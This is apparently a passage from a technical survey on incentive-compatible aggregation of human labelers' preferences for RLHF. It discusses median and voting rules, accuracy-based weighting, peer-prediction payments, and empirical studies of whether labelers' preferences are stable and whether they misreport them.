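If each of k labelers is equally likely to be chosen and answers n comparisons, the largest gain under a random dictatorship is about 0.68/(k√n). With 100 labelers, this gain is below 0.01 even if each answers only one comparison, while the plain median needs about 4,600 comparisons per labeler to guarantee the same bound. Random dictatorship keeps the gain small by giving each labeler little influence, but it does not make the estimates more accurate.

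With several features, predicted votes depend on the relative strengths of a labeler's preferences. For the earlier labeler with weights of 2 and 0.2, the algorithm would cast the wrong vote about 26% of the time on queries where the outputs differ only in the second feature, unless the labeler overstated the weaker preference. Counting only the direction of each preference makes exaggeration useless when the algorithm observes the labeler's parameter, but exaggeration can still help the labeler when the algorithm has to estimate that parameter.

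Predicted votes can be unreliable in real datasets. In the Moral Machine data, the fitted parameters correctly predicted only 60% of held-out answers. Their log loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, was 1.005, compared with 0.693 for a coin toss. The estimates therefore gave some information about which option people would choose but greatly overstated how certain those choices were. This supports using votes instead of estimated strengths, but a rule that relied on the predicted votes would contradict people's actual choices about 40% of the time.

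The welfare losses in the table are also calculated as if the fitted parameters were people's true preferences. Estimation error makes people seem to disagree more than they do, so the 41.8% loss for Moral Machine may be too high. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated a related quantity, how much including one person's data changes another person's utility, twice, using two random halves of everyone's answers. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.90 for kidney allocation but only 0.08 for Moral Machine. VCG charges measure a similar effect, so charges computed from data like Moral Machine's would be mostly noise.

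### Weights that follow past accuracy

Instead of estimating what each labeler wants, a platform can keep track of how often each has been right. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, study tasks that have a correct answer, such as whether a road is congested. In each round, every worker reports a probability that the first of two responses is correct. The platform takes a weighted average of the reports, trains the model on it, and later learns the truth. It then updates each worker's weight:

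new weight = old weight × (1 − α · (r − y)²)

Here r is the worker's report, y is 1 if the first response was correct and 0 otherwise, and α is a small step size. If a round has several prompts, the platform averages the squared errors. Workers want to maximize their total weight over all rounds, because weight brings them influence or pay.

To see why honesty is optimal, let b be the probability the worker really believes. The expected squared error is

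(r − b)² + b(1 − b)

The first term is smallest when r equals b, and the second does not depend on the report. With b = 0.6 and α = 0.1, an honest worker expects to lose 2.4% of their weight in a round, and one who reports certainty expects to lose 4%. Later weights are multiples of the current one, so a lie lowers them too.

Small changes to the formula can remove this property. Hedge, a standard method in online learning, instead multiplies the weight by e^(−η(r − y)²), where η is a learning rate. If η is 1 and a worker believes the probability is 0.8, the expected factor is 0.874 for an honest report and 0.881 for a report of 0.9, so the worker gains by overstating their confidence.

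Hao and Duan measure performance by regret, the platform's total squared error minus that of the best single worker. With N workers and T rounds, their rule's regret is at most 3√(T ln N / 2). For five workers, the average excess error is therefore at most 0.12 per round after 500 rounds and 0.012 after 50,000. For comparison, a worker who always reports 50% has a squared error of 0.25 per round.

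Two common alternatives, the median and expectation-maximization (EM) weighting, can have regret proportional to T, so their average error never approaches that of the best worker. The median fails if most workers are usually wrong while one is always right. EM weighting estimates the correct answers from the workers' agreement and gives more weight to workers who match those estimates. It can settle on the majority's answer when that answer is wrong, and it also rewards lying. If everyone else says the road is clear, a worker who suspects congestion gets more weight by saying it is clear too.

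The method tolerates some errors in the later verification. If the platform records the wrong truth with probability ε, the best report for a worker with belief b is (1 − 2ε)b + ε. With ε = 0.1, a worker whose belief is 0.9 should report 0.82. This noise leads workers to understate their confidence, whereas noise in a labeler's own answers leads to exaggeration. The total gain from such misreports is at most of order ε²√T, and the average regret increases by at most 2ε.

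Hao and Duan also claim regret of order √T when the platform can ask only one worker per round, drawn with probability proportional to weight. The proof fails when it replaces 1/N with 2β/N, where β is the minimum weight. This step is valid only if β is at least 1/2, but the theorem sets β close to 0 when T is large. The rule itself also has a problem. If even the best worker makes mistakes, every worker's weight eventually falls close to the same minimum, β, and the platform chooses almost at random.

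#### Tests on simulated workers and radio data

In a simulation with five workers, the most accurate worker's reports were within 0.1 of the truth. After 500 rounds, this worker had more than 90% of the total weight. When the platform heard from only one worker per round, this worker's chance of being chosen was close to 80% after 2,500 rounds. The problem with the minimum weight did not appear because this worker was almost perfect. The simulation also put the median at a disadvantage, since three of the five workers always leaned toward the wrong answer.

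Hao and Duan then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to tell whether radio channels were busy. The data came from about 500,000 recorded WiFi transmissions, and the workers' beliefs came from radio measurements of varying quality. Over 20 rounds, their method corrected the original model's errors more often than the median, EM weighting, Hedge and two other methods did. The test shows that the weighting favors accurate sources, but it provides no evidence about how people respond to the incentive.

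#### Questions without a correct answer

The method depends on a correct answer that arrives later. A navigation service can get one from road sensors, such as California's nearly 40,000 traffic detectors. When workers choose between a short response and a detailed one, no comparable answer arrives. If the platform treats the majority's opinion as the truth instead, it rewards workers for agreeing with the majority, as EM weighting does.

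Matching the best single worker is also the wrong goal for matters of taste. It makes sense when one worker knows the most about traffic, but when labelers simply want different things, giving one of them 90% of the weight comes close to a dictatorship. The truthfulness proof assumes that workers care only about their weight. A labeler with a stake in what the model learns might accept a lower weight later in return for influencing the training data now.

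### Payment for agreement

When there is no correct answer to check against, a platform can still compare labelers' answers with one another. Paying labelers just for agreeing doesn't ensure honesty, because they could agree every time by all picking the first output on the screen. Peer prediction rules use other people's reports to set payments so that honesty is an equilibrium: each person does best by being honest as long as the others are honest. Early versions required the platform to know people's prior beliefs or to ask everyone to predict the others' answers as well.

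Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a version that needs only one comparison from each labeler. It uses three outputs, A, B and C. Labeler i compares A with B, labeler j compares C with B, and labeler k compares C with A. An answer s is 1 if the labeler prefers the first output named and −1 otherwise. Labeler i receives

sᵢsⱼ − sᵢsₖ

This payment gives labeler i a bonus for agreeing with j and a penalty for agreeing with k, for a total of 2, 0 or −2. If i prefers A to B, this suggests that A is good and B is bad. Other labelers are then more likely to prefer C to B than to prefer C to A, so i can expect to agree with j more often than with k.

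For example, suppose the outputs have qualities of 1, 0 and −1 in an unknown order, and everyone's answers follow the Bradley-Terry-Luce model with these qualities. If labeler i prefers A to B, the chance that j prefers C to B is 58%, and the chance that k prefers C to A is 42%. On average, an honest answer then earns 0.33, the opposite answer loses 0.33, and an answer that ignores the outputs earns 0.

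Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium whenever the labelers' answers are noisy observations of the same underlying qualities and satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This condition requires that if people tend to prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C more often than they prefer A to B or B to C. Among equilibria in which everyone uses the same strategy, none pays more than honesty, but one in which everyone reports the opposite of what they think pays the same. The platform may need to collect up to six times as many pairs as it otherwise would to get the comparisons needed to compute payments.

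The payment depends on three recorded answers, so errors in estimating a labeler's parameter cannot affect it. But the payment does not discourage labelers from removing noise from their answers. In the example, a labeler who knows which output is really better earns 0.51 by always naming it and 0.33 by reporting a noisy judgment. The proof excludes this case by assuming that labelers know only their momentary judgment.

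#### Rewarding agreement on rankings

In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ask labelers to rank several outputs and pay them for each pair they order the same way as a randomly chosen peer. They warn that paying for agreement can make people hide minority opinions. For example, an evaluator who expects others to call nearly every submission acceptable would do the same, even for one they privately consider weak.

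Comparisons avoid this problem if nobody can tell in advance which output is likely to be more popular. The labeler's own judgment is then the best clue to what a peer will say. For two outputs whose qualities differ by 1, two honest labelers each name the better one 73% of the time and agree 61% of the time. If the peer names the better one only 55% of the time, they still agree 52% of the time. The method can therefore accommodate labelers with different levels of noise.

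The guarantee is also stronger in that it holds for labelers who dislike risk. As long as the others are honest, a labeler is more likely to be paid at least a given amount by being honest, whatever that amount is. However, the method needs more than one labeler to compare the same pair, whereas the bonus-penalty payment can work with a single labeler per pair.

Labelers could still earn more by coordinating on something they can all see. If everyone always chooses the longer output, they agree 100% of the time. The bonus-penalty payment has the same weakness. When three outputs have different lengths and appear in random order, choosing the longer one earns 0.67 on average, twice as much as honesty in the earlier example. Following length is also an equilibrium, because a labeler who expects the others to do it does best by doing it too. Both papers compare honesty only with strategies that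 treat the outputs alike until the labeler judges them, so their results that honesty pays best don't cover strategies like this.

#### Labelers with different tastes

Both methods assume that labelers observe the same underlying qualities and differ only in their noise, whereas in the median and voting models each labeler has their own θ.

Suppose 70% of labelers always prefer shorter outputs and 30% always prefer longer ones, and everyone knows this. Output A is long, B is short and C is in between. Labeler i compares A with B and prefers A. Labeler j has a 30% chance of preferring C to B, and labeler k has a 70% chance of preferring C to A. Under the bonus-penalty payment, members of the majority earn 0.8 on average by answering honestly, but labeler i loses 0.8 by answering honestly and earns 0.8 by lying, so the platform would pay members of the minority to report the majority's taste.

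Such a large reversal requires labelers to know they are in the minority. People who treat their own taste as a clue to everyone else's might still answer honestly. The 2024 method was tested on sushi-preference and music-listening data, which do not fully satisfy its assumptions, and overall it still gave people a stronger incentive to report truthfully than falsely. Some people with unusual tastes might still have earned more by lying.

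Both methods assume that labelers care only about the payment. If a labeler also cares about the resulting policy, the platform can try to outweigh that interest with larger payments, which works when honest answers earn more than false ones. But if a labeler knows their taste is unusual, larger payments only increase the reward for hiding it, and the platform loses the evidence of disagreement it would need to weigh the minority's interests.

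## Whether labelers behave as the models assume

Most of the guarantees so far assume a labeler who has a fixed reward parameter, answers with Bradley-Terry-Luce noise, cares about the final policy and understands the rule well enough to exploit it. Studies of real people are relevant to each of these assumptions, though most of the studies had other purposes.

### Do preferences stay the same?

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They analyzed responses from 404 people who completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons each over up to two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, people differed from their own usual answers to these six comparisons 6–20% of the time.

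This alone does not contradict the model. A labeler with a fixed parameter would switch from their usual answer 6% of the time if the two options differed in reward by 2.8, and 20% of the time if they differed by 1.4. The model also predicts more switching between options of similar value, which is what Keswani and colleagues found.

The weights are better evidence of change. The researchers fitted a separate logistic model to each person's answers in each session, and the longer the gap between two sessions, the less that person's models agreed. Estimation error alone would make the models disagree, but the disagreement wouldn't grow with the gap. The trend was weak (rank correlation −0.12). Many people also came to rely on fewer features, perhaps because they were tired or had settled on what mattered to them.

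For language models, much of the evidence comes from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of AI responses. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 1,396 participants, who each rated about 21 responses over a median of six conversations. They found stable differences in how much weight people put on features such as response length. On a standardized scale, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If those weights are normally distributed, about 9% of people prefer shorter responses. But for most features, the weights varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people.

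Chen and colleagues' estimates for individuals were too unreliable to be of much use. When they estimated each person's weights from two random halves of that person's conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.021. Their simulations show that estimation error would produce correlations this low even if people really do differ; for length, the simulated correlation was 0.044. A standard formula relating reliability to the amount of data implies that a reliability of 0.8 would require about 250 conversations per person. A rule that estimates one parameter per labeler from six conversations would therefore mostly aggregate noise.

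People's general wishes are more stable than their judgments of particular outputs. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years, and 92.0% still endorsed what they had originally written about how an AI should behave. But when the same people both rated and ranked four models after talking to them, the model they rated highest was also the one they ranked first only 68.8% of the time.

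### Is the inconsistency random?

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many annotations do not record a settled preference. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which one person rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of them the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three separate occasions.

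The researchers then classified 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges. They judged 25 to be "non-attitudes", where the person had no real preference, and 14 to be preferences the person constructed on the spot. These figures describe only the inconsistent cases, so they do not imply that most annotations reflect no real preference.

Non-attitudes, where a labeler has no preference, can fit the Bradley-Terry-Luce model quite well as reward differences of 0. The model fails when the labeler follows a cue such as wording or length, because the answers then lean in one direction.

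Ghafouri and colleagues found signs of inconsistent labeling in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Among pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores 13.19 points higher than the other half. The abstract by Ghafouri and colleagues presents this gap as the effect of filtering, but removing the less consistent half would raise the average by only half as much, about 6.6 points. Part of the gap may also come from the scale itself. Two scores above 90 cannot differ by 15 points, so people who rate nearly everything that high will look consistent. The result shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the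 consistent raters are right. The paper leaves open whether filtering would improve a trained model.

Length may be another such cue. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, every additional 100 characters in a model's first response multiplied the odds that a participant would choose it by 1.57. Some people may want more detail, while others may take length as a sign of quality without reading closely, and the two groups can't be told apart from their choices alone.

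### What a wrong noise model does to the guarantee

Suppose a labeler slightly prefers short outputs, with a weight of −0.2 on length, and the outputs in each pair differ by one unit of length. The labeler reads four out of five pairs carefully and skims the rest, picking whichever output is longer. The labeler picks the longer output in 45% of the pairs read carefully, and so in 0.8 × 45% + 20% = 56% of all pairs. The algorithm, which assumes pure Bradley-Terry-Luce noise, estimates a weight of 0.24. After 10,000 comparisons, its 95% interval runs from 0.20 to 0.28, so it assigns almost no probability to the correct sign.

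If this labeler decides the median and the policy can set length anywhere from −1 to 1, honest answers lead to the longest possible outputs and give the labeler a utility of −0.2. If they instead answer as if the weight were −3 whenever they read carefully, they pick the longer output only 24% of the time, the policy makes outputs as short as possible, and their utility rises to 0.2. The expected gain from exaggerating is about 0.29 with 25 comparisons and approaches 0.40 as the number of comparisons grows.

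Theorem 4.1 gives a limit on the gain from misreporting that shrinks with more comparisons, but it assumes that the confidence set from truthful answers contains the labeler's true parameter. Here the set shrinks around a false parameter, so more data increases the gain from exaggerating. Careless answers do less damage if the errors favor neither option. A labeler with a weight of 2 who answers one pair in ten at random gets an estimate near 1.68. The confidence interval eventually excludes 2, but the estimate still has the right sign, which is all the median rule uses on a box.

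Preferences that change between sessions also make confidence sets too narrow. Suppose a labeler's weight is equally likely to be 0.8 or −0.4 in each session, so it averages 0.2. The labeler answers 2,000 comparisons in each of five sessions. There is a 19% chance that at least four sessions have the negative weight, which gives the pooled estimate the wrong sign. The confidence interval extends only about 0.04 on either side of the estimate and almost never contains 0.2. More comparisons per session would not help, because the error comes from having only five sessions.

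A designer who treated each session as a single observation would get an interval of about 0.5 on either side of the estimate. This interval measures the uncertainty more fairly, but it usually includes 0, so a pessimistic algorithm would often stay neutral. Correcting the confidence sets therefore restores the assumption behind the guarantee but gives labelers a larger incentive to exaggerate.

The designer could also add skimming to the noise model. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such richer models are available, but argue that an absent preference and one that depends on wording need different treatment. The richer model also has an identification problem. In the length example, a careful labeler with a weight of 0.24 and a skimming labeler with a weight of −0.2 both pick the longer output 56% of the time, so no number of such comparisons can tell them apart. The designer would need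 other evidence, such as reading times or pairs in which the longer output is padded with obvious nonsense.

### Do people try to steer what an algorithm learns?

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player. They recruited 750 people and analyzed data from 657 of them. They told half of the participants that the system would recommend music to them at the end, and the other half that the study was about what the general population likes. Before the second of two five-minute sessions, they told some participants that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and others that it would pay more attention to listening time. The player actually chose songs at random throughout.

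Participants who expected recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs on average than those who did not. The effect was larger for people who used music platforms more than once a week (4.7 songs) than for others (1.5), which fits the idea that people with more at stake try harder to steer the system. Participants also responded to how the algorithm was described. Those who believed it tracked likes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who believed it tracked listening time.

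The effect of describing what the algorithm tracked is weaker evidence of strategy than it looks. A purely strategic participant who expected no recommendations would have had no reason to care what the algorithm tracked, yet Cen and colleagues found no clear sign that the description mattered more to participants who expected recommendations. Some participants may have responded to the description because they wanted to help the researchers. The effect of expecting recommendations is harder to explain by a wish to help, because participants who expected them also clicked more on controls that nobody had mentioned.

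Giving more feedback is also different from giving false feedback, which participants described only in a survey afterward. One had liked a song they hated to hear similar bands. Others withheld likes from songs they enjoyed so they wouldn't get too many similar ones. About 47% of participants described clearly strategic behavior on real platforms, but this figure is rough. The researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers ten times, and the share had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across those runs.

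People may also change their behavior to influence what an AI learns, even when that costs them money. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. According to WashU, the researchers' university, each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and those who believed they were training an AI were more likely to seek a fair share even if it cost them a few dollars.

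Treiman and colleagues conclude that developers cannot assume such training data are unbiased. However, these participants may have been reporting truthfully in the sense used here, since someone can want an AI to be fairer than they are.

Neither experiment asked people to compare outputs for a shared reward model. A music listener gets the full benefit of steering their own recommendations, whereas a labeler is one of many who influence a single policy. The experiments show that ordinary people will adapt their behavior to a learning algorithm, but not how often labelers misreport.

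### Do labelers know enough to gain by lying?

Conitzer and colleagues suggest that people may have less incentive to manipulate if they don't know how others will vote or which voting rule applies. This uncertainty helps against elaborate lies, such as the earlier example that exploited another labeler's disc-shaped confidence set. But a labeler can exaggerate a single preference under the median rule just by answering every similar pair the same way, and this works whatever the others do.

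Labelers find it harder to lie to their advantage when there are several features. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024) reports a user study in which people misjudged how much different features counted in an algorithm's decisions, and more so when there were more features or the weights were uneven. Labelers who misjudge a rule this way may hurt themselves, like the earlier labeler who tripled both weights, which hid the weaker preference.

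Labelers may not know their own reward weights. Chen and colleagues found that participants' priorities among seven abstract qualities, such as factuality and creativity, did not predict how much weight they gave to length. But participants who had asked for shorter answers in written feedback did give length less weight. Labelers can therefore probably exaggerate a preference they can name, such as a dislike of long answers, more easily than one they have never noticed.

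### What a small ε means in practice

Limiting the gain from lying to a small ε deters a labeler only if the drawbacks of lying outweigh that gain. In the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, a labeler choosing between two outputs whose rewards differ by 0.01 picks the better one 50.25% of the time. A gain of 0.01 is therefore almost too small to notice, and any real effort needed to lie would outweigh it. But exaggerating may take less effort than answering honestly, in which case effort would not deter lying.

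How much the gain matters also depends on how often the labeler benefits from it. Utility in the model is an average per prompt, so an interest group that cares about a million of the system's answers would gain 10,000 units of reward in total from an ε of 0.01. That is 10 units per comparison if the group answered 1,000 of them. Someone who labels for pay and never uses the system may gain nothing from the same lie.

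A small ε means labelers have little reason to lie, but it does not limit how much a lie harms others. Suppose labelers 1 and 2 have known weights of −1 and 0.1 on a single feature, and labeler 3 has a true weight of 0.02 and answers 25 comparisons. Under the plain median, labeler 3 gains only 0.019 by exaggerating, but the exaggeration raises the expected value of z from 0.04 to almost 1, so labeler 1 loses 0.96.

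A platform might try to measure ε by having a computer search for profitable lies, as researchers do for learned auction rules. An and Du warn that such a search can miss the most profitable lies and make a rule look more truthful than it is.

### Whose preference does the platform want?

The models assume that a labeler's own preference is what the platform wants to know. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that this is often not the case, and distinguishes three roles for labelers. Under "extension", labelers apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to review. Under "evidence", they help establish a fact, which may be about what the community prefers. Under "authority", they represent the public in deciding how the system should behave.

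OpenAI's InstructGPT project is Coyne's main example of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used agreement with their own labels to select labelers, with a soft cutoff of 75%. An annotator in this role who truthfully reports a personal taste is doing the job badly, so strategyproofness with respect to that taste is irrelevant. The designers can also overrule any answer they dislike.

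Such checks make it harder to steer the model, but they also give labelers a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a labeler shares the designers' preferences exactly and the outputs in each pair differ in reward by 1. If the labeler answers with Bradley-Terry-Luce noise, they pick the output the designers consider better 73% of the time, which is below the cutoff. They can raise this to 88% by answering as if their preferences were twice as strong.

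Consistency checks have the same effect. An honest labeler with a reward difference of 0.2 who sees the same pair twice gives conflicting answers 50% of the time, compared with 9% for one who answers as if the difference were 3. A platform that removed inconsistent labelers would tend to keep those who exaggerate and lose honest ones with weak preferences.

Coyne recommends choosing the role task by task. For factual accuracy, such as whether a medication dose is correct, annotators provide evidence, and agreement between them is a reasonable check. Scoring them against an answer verified later, as Hao and Duan do, also fits this role. For style, Coyne favors extension because the company has a legitimate interest in how its product communicates. For offensiveness, annotators provide evidence of community standards, so a platform should not treat disagreement among them as error.

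Political controversy best fits the models in which labelers' own preferences count. Coyne recommends authority here, because reasonable people disagree and the public has a claim to decide. Users and interest groups also have the most to gain from steering the model on these questions. Checking labelers for agreement would defeat the purpose of asking them, so the aggregation rule itself has to discourage misreporting. The authority model also calls for choosing annotators at random from the population, which would keep an interest group from filling the pool with its own members but would not stop a randomly chosen supporter from exaggerating.
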